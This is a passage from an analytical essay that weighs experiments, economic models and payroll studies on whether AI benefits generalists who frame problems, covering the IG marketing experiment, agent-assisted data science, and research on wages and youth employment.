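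Other technologists simply pasted in what AI gave them, according to Harvard Business Review. Bojinov told Charter, a publication about work, that people who know little about a field are "just performing at the baseline of the model." Spoiling good text would be a different problem, because outsiders could do better by leaving it alone. If they can only pass on what AI produces, their work will improve whenever the model does, and the gap will close once the model writes as well as an expert using it.

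The experiment was small, as Charter notes. Only some of the 12 web analysts used AI, so the experts' average with AI comes from a handful of people. The lack of a significant difference between such small groups doesn't show that they were equally good. The rise in the technologists' planning score, from 3.02 to 4.05, is more convincing because that group was larger. The scores also reflect what IG's executives wanted, and some readers may prefer the shorter, plainer articles.

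### Whether planning an article counts as framing

At IG, AI cut the technologists' disadvantage in planning from 0.80 points to 0.07, but when everyone had AI, the technologists' articles were still about half a point worse than the analysts'. This is nearly the reverse of what advocates of generalists usually expect, which is that AI will take over execution and leave the conceptual work to people.

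Rand concludes that AI helps everyone, including novices, more with generating ideas and framing problems than with execution. If this holds generally, generalists would have no advantage over specialists in framing, because anyone with AI could frame a problem about equally well. Framing would also be too common to earn good pay, contrary to premise 6.

But planning these articles was a narrow kind of framing, because it followed a template and IG had already decided to attract readers with articles about investing. Nobody had to ask whether customers would be better served by a warning about how much money they might lose. Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the result by saying that AI helps outsiders most when the knowledge a task requires is abstract and easy to write down. An outline with headings and keywords fits that description better than a decision about what a company should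 try to achieve does.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) also suggests that AI is much worse at some kinds of conceptual work than others. It tested three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 615 questions about business cases. The models scored close to full marks on well-defined tasks such as interpreting data. They did worst on open-ended advice that also required weighing the facts of a particular case. Even so, for all but 43 questions, at least one of the three models scored above 70 percent.

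The best reading of the IG result is that AI makes people more equal at the parts of framing that follow a known format. AI could help anyone list possible reasons why patients leave the emergency department before seeing a doctor, along with possible remedies, but working out which apply would still require knowledge of that hospital.

### Knowledge distance

Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute the difference between the marketers and the technologists to knowledge distance, since the technologists started further from the task. Distance depends on the task as well as the person. A clarinetist can pick up the saxophone fairly easily because both are woodwinds, but will struggle with the violin. IG's data scientists were highly skilled and comfortable with AI, but their expertise was far from marketing.

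Distance matters partly because AI's mistakes are hard to see. Traditional software generally gives the right answer or visibly fails, and some earlier AI systems estimated their own uncertainty. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that people without expertise in a field can't tell generative AI's errors from its correct answers. In the IG experiment, the technologists deleted lines that served a purpose, so people without expertise may not recognize AI's good work either.

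The marketers had never written these articles, but Olga Pirog, who led IG's work on data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that they "knew what good content looked like" and that AI supplied the hands-on skill. This suggests that premise 5 is half right. People may need to know a field well enough to criticize work in it, but not well enough to do the work unaided. But Pirog also said that nobody develops taste or judgment without doing the work. If so, it may be hard to learn to criticize work in a field without having done it.

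In InnoCentive's prize contests, solvers were slightly more likely to win when a problem lay further from their own field. This seems to conflict with the IG result, but InnoCentive solvers used methods they had already mastered, and the companies' scientists judged the results. The technologists at IG had to rely on AI for marketing expertise and judge it themselves. Distance from a field may do little harm, and even some good, when outsiders contribute what they know and someone closer to the problem decides whether it works.

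None of IG's three groups consisted of generalists. The technologists were specialists working far outside their field, and someone who had spent two years in software and two in marketing might have done as well as the marketers. If AI lets people do expert-level work in fields close to what they know but not in distant ones, a person with moderate knowledge of four fields could do such work in or near all of them, while a specialist could do so only in or near one. This is probably the strongest argument for generalists that the experiment supports, but it needs evidence that moderate knowledge is enough in fields more demanding than marketing.

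Bojinov expects people to become more general within a field. For example, he doubts that anyone will make a career of search engine optimization, but thinks knowledge of marketing as a whole will remain vital. A marketer with that broad knowledge, like Andrew Ng's recruiter, would be a generalist only within one field.

### Salespeople and technical support staff

The experiments at Procter & Gamble and IG each gave people a single assignment, but researchers connected with the business school INSEAD followed 316 employees of a European technology services company for three months. They randomly chose which of 42 teams would get an AI assistant with access to the company's own knowledge, while the other teams worked as usual.

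*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports that employees with the AI assistant worked with more colleagues and shared knowledge more often than those without. Specialists gained more "knowledge centrality", which roughly means they became more important in the network through which colleagues share what they know. Generalists gained more in productivity, measured by the number of projects they carried out.

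So AI did not make specialists less useful to their colleagues, even though it could answer many questions from the company's records, possibly because it let generalists take on more projects, which raised questions only a specialist could answer. Generalists may therefore need less depth of their own as long as they can ask specialists nearby. A freelancer who works only with AI wouldn't have that help.

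These generalists differ somewhat from the people Epstein and Shipper had in mind, though. Another version of the abstract, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, identifies the specialists as technical support personnel and the generalists as sales staff. Someone who has sold software for 20 years deals with many parts of the business but may have had a very narrow career. Salespeople and support staff also differ in many ways besides breadth, including how easily they can take on another project.

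The number of projects doesn't show whether anyone chose better projects or did them well. Greater demand for specialists' knowledge also doesn't mean the specialists were paid more. Answering colleagues' questions may even have taken time from the work their managers reward.

### Working outside one's field with an agent

All three experiments used AI assistants that were much less capable than today's agents, which can carry out a long series of steps on their own. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) likewise criticizes earlier research on AI and productivity for testing only tools that complete text or hold a conversation. According to Wharton's *From Asking to Doing*, the proportion of users who hand AI a whole day's worth of human work has grown almost tenfold since the start of 2026.

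People also often use AI for other occupations' work. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) covers more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Excluding tasks common to many jobs, such as summarizing and scheduling, 43.5 percent of the work messages concerned another occupation's tasks. For designers, the figure was 75 percent. The messages show what people attempted but not how well it turned out.

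In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company attempt a data science task with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The technology company had used the same exercise to assess job applicants.

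Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to find a substitute. Working alone, the agent made the basic mistake of using the same data to define leavers and to predict them. For example, if it labels people as leavers when their working hours drop sharply, a model trained to predict those labels from working hours will seem very accurate. This is because the model reproduces the agent's own rule, without having learned anything about who leaves.

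Ma and colleagues divided participants into experts and novices by their self-rated experience and skill in data science, not by job title.

| Result | 8 experts | 12 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 | 6 |
| Average score for the soundness of the work | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Models with the circular mistake | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

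The novices finished more but understood less. Two designers handed in complete reports but scored zero for understanding. One of them had sent the agent only two messages. In the first, the designer pasted in the instructions and asked for a plan.

However, expertise did not guarantee that people would catch the circular mistake. None of the 11 people whose models contained it noticed it, and four of them were experts. The only two people who spotted or deliberately avoided the mistake were data scientists. One expert handed everything to a group of agents and ran out of time to review the result. Deep expertise seems to have made it possible to catch the mistake, but only for people who looked closely.

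The study also found that experts more often explored the data and broke the problem into parts before letting the agent build anything, while novices more often left those decisions to the agent. One product manager had the opportunity to frame the problem but knew too little to do so. He gave the agent only introductory information and explained that he would have given it far more "if I had an opinion based on my prior learnings."

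In a separate exercise without AI, people from outside the technical field were readier to question the purpose of the work. Designers asked why the analysis was needed and questioned the problem itself, and product managers asked who the results were for, while data scientists and software engineers went straight to the method. This modestly supports premise 4, that generalists frame problems better. But these designers were specialists in design, and questioning the purpose would not have helped them find the circular mistake.

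The study had 20 participants from one company and no random assignment, so its results are only hypotheses to test. The time limit also mattered, since job applicants had been given several days. With more time, experts might have finished their more careful work, and novices might have asked a colleague. A newer model might also avoid the circular mistake without help, and then the novices' approach would have worked well here.

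AI can already help people answer questions far outside their own field when those questions have definite answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' average accuracy on a set of biology tests rose from about 5 percent without AI to over 17 percent with it. On many of the tests, novices with AI came close to experts' scores or beat them. Their overall accuracy was still low, but the result is an exception to the IG pattern because the novices gained a great deal in a field far from their own.

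*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science competition whose participants said that agents sped up the programming but people made the decisions that determined how well a team did. They reported that agents often proposed complicated data processing that lowered the team's score, and that people did better by using industry knowledge that wasn't in the data. The participants may have been inclined to credit themselves.

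A software engineer in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) used agents to do work that would normally require a product analyst, an architect, and security and testing specialists. Answers that used to take days took minutes, and the agents filled gaps in the engineer's skills. This approach depended on a thorough, unambiguous specification and worked less well where older systems were undocumented. It is a single case, but it suggests that an agent can supply skills adjacent to a person's own once somebody has framed the problem in detail.

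Candelon and Bojinov expect the "wall" they found at IG to move as AI improves. It may already have moved for website articles, since two years of progress have probably made unedited drafts much better. For work that nobody can easily check, like the model of departing employees, a better agent will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for an outsider to find. Only new experiments can show which effect is larger. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a registered trial, will again compare individuals and teams with and without AI, but it runs until February 2027.

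Companies can also make up for users' missing expertise by building specialists' knowledge into AI agents. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes how one company did this for A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Employees who used to take their questions to a few specialists can now ask an agent, which in one case found in ten minutes that a strange result came from counting some data twice. The agents spread this kind of knowledge faster than they spread expert judgment, and specialists still write the test questions and correct answers that the company uses to check the agents. The employees asking questions may need less expertise than before, but only because the specialists have enough to keep the agents reliable.

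## What decides who is paid for framing problems

Whether framing problems earns good pay (premise 6) depends on how many other people can do it. An employee who can ask an agent why an A/B test gave a strange result has become more capable, but so have all her colleagues. Economic models disagree about who gains because they make different assumptions about what AI can do and what people know.

### Whether AI takes the easy tasks or the hard ones

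*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains pay by who can do the tasks that machines leave. According to lecture slides with the same title (Autor and Thompson, 2026), a skill pays well only if it serves a goal with market value and few people have the skill. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but far more people could do the guard's job. Median pay is $36,370 a year for guards and $137,380 for controllers.

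In their model, each job is a bundle of tasks that one person has to do, and expertise is measured on a single scale. People can do any task at or below their own level and none above it. Suppose a job has three tasks, at levels 2, 5 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 10, and people's levels are evenly spread. Only the top 20 percent can do the job, because only they can do the hardest task. If a machine takes over the level-5 task, the same 20 percent qualify, but they have more time for the other tasks, so they produce more and earn more. If the machine takes over the level-8 task instead, half the population qualifies, so more people enter the job and pay falls.

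In the full model, pay in a skilled job keeps rising as machines take over the easier tasks one by one, then drops suddenly when they can do the hardest one. A rise in pay for people who frame problems would therefore not show that framing is safe from automation.

The model explains why the accounting clerks and inventory clerks fared so differently. Computers left accounting clerks to reconcile accounts and solve problems, and left inventory clerks to count and stock goods. The slides also give proofreaders and taxi drivers as examples.

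| Occupation (United States, 1980–2018) | Tasks that machines took over | Change in real hourly pay | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mostly easier ones | +39% | −32% |
| Proofreaders | Mostly easier ones | +44% | −60% |
| Inventory clerks | Mostly harder ones | −13% | +175% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Mostly harder ones | +16% | +249% |
| Other occupations | Mixed | +20% | +49% |

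In 1980 inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks. By 2018 accounting clerks earned nearly half as much again as inventory clerks.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by scoring the tasks in official job descriptions based on their vocabulary. A task counts as expert if its description uses rare words that belong mostly to one field. For example, "elasticity" fits because it nearly always signals economics, while "pernicious" is also rare but doesn't fit because it could appear in any field.

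When the expertise an occupation required rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its hourly pay rose by about 1.8 percent and its employment fell by about 5 percent, compared with other occupations. (The paper reports the pay increase as 18 percent for a full standard deviation.) These figures imply that total pay in the occupation fell by about 3 percent, even though the people who still qualified earned more per hour.

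Those are correlations, but Autor and Thompson also ran a test that comes closer to showing cause. They predicted how each occupation would change if it lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Pay fell in occupations where the routine tasks had been among the hardest and rose where they had been among the easiest. They found the predicted effect on employment only after leaving out four occupations, including telephone operators, in which employment had collapsed. The evidence is therefore stronger for pay than for employment.

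The measure also works badly for the people who probably do the most framing. Among managers and executives, occupations that scored higher on expertise tended to pay less. Autor and Thompson attribute this to vague descriptions of executive work, such as "prepare plans". Vocabulary may be a poor guide to how hard framing is, because deciding what an organization should do can be hard even when the task is easy to describe in plain words.

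### If many people can do the framing that remains

On this theory, AI's effect on framers' pay depends on whether framing is harder or easier than the work AI takes over. A number theorist who poses new conjectures is like the accounting clerk, because few people can do the work that remains if AI does the calculations. But a designer of scheduling software is like the inventory clerk if programming was the only thing that kept other people from designing it and anyone who has run a warehouse can say what it should do.

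Autor and Thompson make a similar prediction for software. AI takes over senior engineers' easier work, such as routine debugging, so their pay will probably rise. But it also takes over the hardest thing junior engineers do, which is writing code that works. Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall and employment possibly to rise, as people enter who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills. Advocates of generalists expect people like these to prosper, but in this model their entry lowers pay.

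AI can make some generalists better off even if premise 6 is false and framing becomes too common to earn a premium. Suppose a programming job pays $90,000 and a generalist who can't program earns $50,000 elsewhere. If AI makes programming skill unnecessary and the job's pay falls to $65,000, she gains $15,000 by taking it, while the programmers already there each lose $25,000.

The law can also keep a skill scarce. If AI can diagnose complex conditions, nurse practitioners could take over some of doctors' work and earn more, but Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to try to block them.

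The study of occupations partly supports Andrew Ng's forecast that broader roles will pay more. Holding expertise constant, an occupation that gained 10 percent more tasks had about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent higher employment. But adding easy tasks also lowered a job's average expertise, which was associated with lower pay. A recruiter who takes on scheduling may therefore gain less than one who starts deciding what kind of person the company needs.

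Framing could also become a new form of expertise. About 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. Autor and Thompson write that "someone must decide what problems AI should solve," but they warn that the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not the ones whose old expertise lost its value.

### Workers and solvers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) builds on a model of how companies pass hard problems upward. Everyone in the model has the same amount of time, but some people know more than others. Problems vary in difficulty, and people who can't solve one can ask someone more knowledgeable, which takes some of that person's time. Less knowledgeable people therefore become "workers", who handle ordinary cases, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who spend all their time on the exceptions.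 For example, a junior lawyer who reviews contracts and takes unusual clauses to a partner is a worker, and the partner is a solver.

Companies can then use AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. Computing power is plentiful, so human time remains the limit.

Suppose the agents are what Ide and Talamàs call "basic" autonomous AI, meaning they can work alone and know as much as a junior lawyer. The best partners can each support many of these cheap agents, so they stop helping junior lawyers. The strongest juniors become solvers themselves, so more people specialize in problem solving, and the other juniors have to turn to less knowledgeable partners. The most knowledgeable people gain, while the least knowledgeable face competition from AI and get worse help than before.

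If the agents know as much as a partner, the least knowledgeable juniors take their questions to AI, and the weakest partners go back to reviewing contracts. This "advanced" AI moves people away from problem solving. Those who know least gain because expert help is cheap, and those who know most gain because they can give routine work to very capable agents.

If AI can only give advice, it doesn't compete with juniors for work, so the least knowledgeable people gain most. The most knowledgeable people are worse off than they would be with autonomous AI, because AI competes with their advice and can't do routine work for them. Total output is also lower than with autonomous AI. Ide and Talamàs suggest that this difference between the two kinds of AI explains why some studies find that AI narrows differences between workers and others find that it widens them.

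A forecast that people will move up to harder problems therefore depends on AI staying basic. In software, AI may already be advanced, since METR found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on its coding and optimization tasks.

The model's solvers also differ from people who frame problems, because they receive problems that are already defined. A solver earns more by knowing more than others do. Knowledge is again measured on a single scale, so someone who knows a little about five fields has no obvious place on it.

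### When AI improves at framing

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) model knowledge as having two dimensions. Their example is health care, where a patient needs both a correct diagnosis and clear communication. A person and a machine working together can solve a problem if, in each dimension, at least one of them knows enough.

To apply this to premise 6, let the two dimensions be technical knowledge and framing. The numbers are invented, but the formulas come from the model. Suppose a person has enough technical knowledge for 50 percent of all problems and enough framing skill for 80 percent, and the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. Each time she helps a machine, it takes her a tenth as long as doing a whole task. Machines are plentiful, so each one costs what it could produce alone, and she keeps the rest of the output.

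A machine with enough technical knowledge for 90 percent of problems and the ability to frame 40 percent solves 36 percent alone (0.9 × 0.4). With her help, it solves 72 percent (0.9 × 0.8). It needs help with 64 percent of its problems, so she has time to support 15.6 machines. If each solved problem is worth 1, she keeps 0.36 per machine, or 5.6 in all.

| Machine's technical level | Machine's framing level | Solved by the machine alone | Solved together | Person's income |
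|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 36% | 72% | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% | 80% | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% | 72% | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 72% | 72% | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 90% | 90% | 0.85 |

Her income rises from 5.6 to 6.7 when the machine improves at technical work, where it is already better than she is, but falls to 3.9 when it improves at framing, where it is worse. By the time it frames as well as she does, her help adds nothing, so she does best by working on problems herself and asking a machine when she gets stuck. After that, further progress helps her again, but only slightly. Ide and Talamàs prove more generally that total labor income falls as AI improves where it is weaker than people and rises as it improves where it is stronger.

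This makes premise 6 depend heavily on premise 3, that people rather than AI will keep framing problems. In the example, pay for framing starts falling long before AI can frame problems as well as people, so people could still be better at it than AI and yet earn less for it every year.

The model assumes that a machine refers the problems it can't solve to a person, but a machine may not detect that it has framed a problem wrongly. If the person in the first row had to check every task, she could support only 10 machines instead of 15.6, and her income would be 3.6.

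Everyone in the basic version of the model is identical, so it doesn't compare generalists with specialists. In an extension with two types of people, the two types may prefer different kinds of AI. Under the model's rule for combining knowledge, a person adds something only in a dimension where she is better than the machine. Someone with moderate knowledge of many fields therefore adds nothing to an AI system that knows more about all of them, unless her breadth has also made her better at framing.

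### Experts at the edge of what is known

*Genius on Demand*, a 2025 paper on AI that creates new knowledge, models questions as points on a line, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from that answer, so their work loses value steadily as questions get farther from it, and is worthless beyond a certain point. "Geniuses" work out each answer afresh, at a cost that grows with the square of the distance. AI geniuses do the same at a higher cost.

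A human genius has almost no advantage over AI on questions close to a known answer, but a large one on questions far from it. If distance reduces AI's performance twice as much as a person's, the person's advantage is 25 times as large at a distance of 0.5 as at 0.1. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect human experts to move to the questions furthest from known answers.

AI can replace routine workers without coming close to matching the best people. If routine work becomes worthless at a distance of 0.4 and a human genius has a cost parameter of 1, AI displaces routine workers completely once its own cost parameter is below 6.25, about six times the genius's.

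These human experts seem more like deep specialists than generalists. The generalist's closest counterpart is the manager, who knows where each question lies and who should handle it, but doesn't answer it. The model includes neither the manager's earnings nor the possibility that AI could do that job too. It also assumes that people keep their advantage at the edge, which AI's recent results in mathematics make less certain.

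### People who can check the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) criticize models that reserve judgment for people, including that of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. They expect AI agents to acquire judgment too, and think verification will be the scarce service. In their model, more computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of checking the result can fall only so far because checking takes human time. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and companies are tempted to use unchecked work.

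Catalini and colleagues expect companies to organize work as a "sandwich", in which people state what they want, machines do it, and people check the result and answer for it. Framing is part of the first step, but they expect much of the income to go to those who do the last, especially whoever has reliable data to check against or can insure customers against mistakes.

They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink, because fewer beginners will gain experience from routine work and experts who record what they know will help train their replacements. The specialists who write test questions and correct answers for a company's A/B-testing agents may already be helping to train theirs.

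The argument is weakest where computers can do the checking. Software can already check mathematical proofs easily. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers may miss the same errors as the AI they check, but proof-checking software follows fixed rules and doesn't have that problem. Verification is more likely to stay scarce where nobody has written down what counts as a correct answer. Writing that down is part of framing, so the same person may be able to earn money from both framing and verification.

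*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* adds checking for mistakes to a model of workers and experts. In this model, a company that lets AI do its junior employees' tasks hires fewer juniors but chooses more knowledgeable ones, because they can catch mistakes only within their own expertise. The company can hire juniors who know less if AI only assists them with their tasks, answers their questions, or helps experts answer those questions.

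The number of workers per expert first falls and later rises as AI improves, so demand for experts may hold up for some time. People with little depth would do best in companies that use AI as an assistant or adviser, and worst where AI does the work and they have to check it. The model doesn't assume that AI's error rate falls as its abilities grow. If better AI does make far fewer mistakes, companies will need less expertise to catch them.

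### What would have to be true for generalists to gain

None of these models includes a generalist. Most measure knowledge on a single scale, and the only two-dimensional model leaves out how people acquire knowledge in either dimension. Their implications for generalists therefore depend on an extra assumption about what breadth does.

| Model | Main assumption | Who gains | What generalists would need |
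|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and Thompson | One person must do all the tasks that machines leave | People who can do the hardest remaining task | Framing is that task, and few others can do it |
| Ide and Talamàs, one dimension | AI agents share one level of knowledge, and computing is plentiful | The most knowledgeable, the least knowledgeable or both, depending on the AI | Breadth counts as knowing more |
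| Ide and Talamàs, two dimensions | A person or a machine can make up for what the other lacks | People who are much better than AI at something | They frame much better than AI |
| Agrawal and colleagues | People's advantage over AI grows with distance from what is known | The most capable experts | The distant questions lie between fields |
| Catalini and colleagues | Human time limits checking | People who can check work or insure it | Breadth helps them check |
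| *Generative AI and Organizational Structure* | Workers can check only what they understand | Knowledgeable workers, where AI does the tasks | Moderate knowledge is enough for checking |

Generalists would be paid well for framing only if they were better at it than both AI and most specialists, and if few other people had the same ability. In the two-dimensional model, their lead over AI must also stay large. I think scarcity is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because AI also gives specialists and beginners access to other fields. Scarcity is most plausible for people who know two or three distant fields well enough to check work in each, since learning even one of them takes years. This group is much smaller than the generalists most advocates have in mind.

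### When owners take the gain

People who frame problems well may not be paid for it, even if the skill is scarce. Whoever suggested the mirrors beside the elevator solved an expensive problem, but the building's owner kept the savings, and any other owner could copy the idea for free. An employee who frames problems well can bargain for a raise only if she can show that her framing led to the solution and that she could do the same for another employer.

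Owners of computing power may also take a share. In the two-dimensional model, people keep all the value of working with machines only because there are always more machines than people can support. Better AI needs less help, so each person can support more machines, and eventually there may be too few. In the example above, she could support 15.6 machines at first and 21.7 after the machine's framing improved to 0.6. If there were 18 machines per person, that improvement would turn a surplus into a shortage. Labor income would then drop suddenly, because people would have to share the gains with the machines' owners. Making AI easier to use can have the same effect, so Ide and Talamàs suggest that governments concerned about labor income ensure a plentiful supply of computing power.

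AI's owners and the workers who use it may also want it to have different skills. A person who frames problems well but has little technical knowledge earns most when the AI is excellent at technical work and poor at framing, while its owner would prefer it to be good at both.

The supply of machines matters in Autor and Thompson's model too. They hold the amount of capital fixed, so its owners earn more as automation advances. They say in their slides that if capital could expand freely, all the benefits would eventually go to workers. Catalini and colleagues see reliable data as the valuable asset, which often belongs to the company even when its experts' knowledge went into it.

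In Autor and Thompson's most extreme case, AI does everything better and more cheaply than people, and no human skill is scarce. Workers now receive roughly 60 percent of the value that industrialized economies produce, but nearly all of it would then go to the owners of machines, land and other scarce assets. Autor and Thompson propose giving every person a share of productive assets from birth, so that people receive income from the machines that replaced their work.

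## Pay, hiring and training since AI took over technical tasks

Nothing like that extreme case has appeared in payroll data so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million American workers whose employers use the payroll company ADP. Employment at these companies rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose about 4 percent even in the occupations most exposed to AI, where a language model could at least halve the time many tasks take.

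### Fewer openings for young workers

The youngest workers are the exception. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Companies hired fewer young people in these occupations but did not dismiss more.

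Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. When they accounted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. That might mean that graduate jobs in general are in trouble, or that AI is best at what universities teach. In a national survey, the gap was only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data.

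*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares companies instead of occupations, using the résumés of 65 million American workers. The researchers counted a company as an adopter once it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. In the May 2026 version, the latest, junior employment at adopters fell about 9 percent relative to other companies in the six quarters after the start of 2023. The decline began only months after ChatGPT's release, which is very early for a technology to have replaced anyone. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If those companies overestimated what AI would do, some of the jobs may come back.

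Danish records seem to contradict this. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, to official data on pay and hours. Young people's employment had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no further at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

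The two studies may both be right, because they measure adoption differently. The Danish study counted employers that encouraged staff to use a chatbot, which most employers in these occupations did. The American study counted companies that had advertised for a specialist to install the technology. Only 3.7 percent had done so, and they were probably changing their work far more. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much on their own.

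Results from other countries are mixed. In Sweden, Lodefalk and co-authors (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 5.5 percent by the first half of 2025, while employment of the oldest workers had risen 1.3 percent. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026) reports no such effect and attributes the trends there to demographic change.

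*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses records of all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. It finds that employment of young workers fell in some AI-exposed occupations, such as software development, but showed no clear decline across exposed occupations as a whole. Low use of AI can't explain the lack of a clear overall decline because, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*, about 35 percent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe.

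The evidence from job advertisements is also inconclusive. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study of 110 economies in which Ando and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was not significantly larger for junior jobs than for senior ones.

### Senior workers and generalists

Senior workers in the United States, who are more likely to direct work than to carry it out, have mostly avoided losses rather than made gains, so the American results are not clearly good news for generalists. In the ADP data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent, well within the range for less exposed ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that senior employment had been growing faster at firms that adopted AI since 2015, and that the trend didn't change after 2022.

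Seniority brings depth as well as breadth. A lawyer who has spent 25 years on inheritance tax is senior but extremely specialized. If her firm keeps her and stops hiring trainees, the statistics will show an advantage for senior staff even though no generalist has benefited. She may also have kept her job because of her clients, her authority over colleagues or her record of sound judgment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest to identifying what protects experienced workers. They scored occupations on "codified" knowledge, which people can learn from books and courses, and on "tacit" knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that need more codified knowledge. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that need more tacit knowledge, and this second pattern held after accounting for education.

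But tacit knowledge can be broad or narrow. The researchers' measure includes the ability to coach others and resolve conflicts, which is useful in most fields, but also mechanical knowledge and the amount of training a job requires. A mechanic who can diagnose an engine by its sound has a lot of tacit knowledge but may know little about other fields.

So far, the data on pay don't support premise 6, that framing is scarce enough to earn good pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in the growth of base pay by age or exposure to AI. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where AI is most useful, so they could miss a premium for framing. Employers may also be slow to change salaries. In Autor and Thompson's theory, automating easy tasks raises pay and automating hard ones lowers it, so the two effects may also be roughly canceling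 out.

### Pay for broad roles and for directing AI

The Danish survey provides rare direct evidence on people whose jobs now include supervising AI. About 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks as a result where employers promoted chatbots, compared with about 8 percent where employers did not. The tasks included reviewing AI's output and writing rules for its use. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on the earnings of people with such tasks, and for chatbot users as a whole they could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. But these people were checking a chatbot's drafts in 2024, which is a much smaller job than directing a team of agents in 2026.

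Chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few people made such a change to affect the average. People also tend to change jobs for higher pay, so the whole 12 points can't be attributed to AI.

Broad jobs may be safer from automation than narrow ones. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a company has more reason to automate a job with few tasks, because it can then do without the worker. If a job has many tasks, automating some frees the worker to do the others better. But a person doesn't need a broad career to do a broad job. The owner of a small bakery does the baking, the accounts and the hiring, and may never have worked anywhere else.

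In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann model how automation affects individual workers. In their model, when a machine takes over one task, a worker's pay depends more on how good she is at the remaining ones. Both generalists and specialists gain if they do those tasks well.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), based on more than a billion job advertisements, reports that 52 percent of jobs are becoming "democratised", meaning that AI takes over expert tasks and leaves easier ones. Another 22 percent are becoming "professionalised", because AI takes over the easier tasks. PwC puts software developers in the first group and recruiters in the second. PwC's *AI's surprising impact on job creation and wages* (2026) reports that professionalised jobs are growing faster than democratised ones.

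PwC sells advice on reorganizing workforces, so it has an interest in finding that jobs are changing quickly. Its figures also measure how much expertise a job needs, not how many fields it covers. If the figures are accurate, faster growth in professionalised jobs helps specialists more than generalists.

None of these studies isolates a premium for framing problems. A good test would compare people of the same age, occupation and rank who have had broad or narrow careers, measuring how their pay changed after their employers adopted AI and how it changed over the same period at employers that did not. Suppose pay grew 8 percent for the broad group and 5 percent for the narrow group at adopters, but 4 and 3 percent elsewhere. The extra reward for breadth that came with AI would be 2 percentage points (3 minus 1). Researchers could score breadth from the résumés that Hosseini and Lichtinger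 used, much as Custódio and colleagues scored chief executives, but they would have to link those résumés to payroll records.

Even that would measure breadth rather than framing. Researchers would also need to know who decided what each project was for and whether the decision turned out well. The pay gap between product managers and engineers would be a simpler measure, but it could have several causes. Besides deciding what software should do, product managers deal with customers and coordinate colleagues, and many engineers also help decide what to build.

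### What companies want from software engineers

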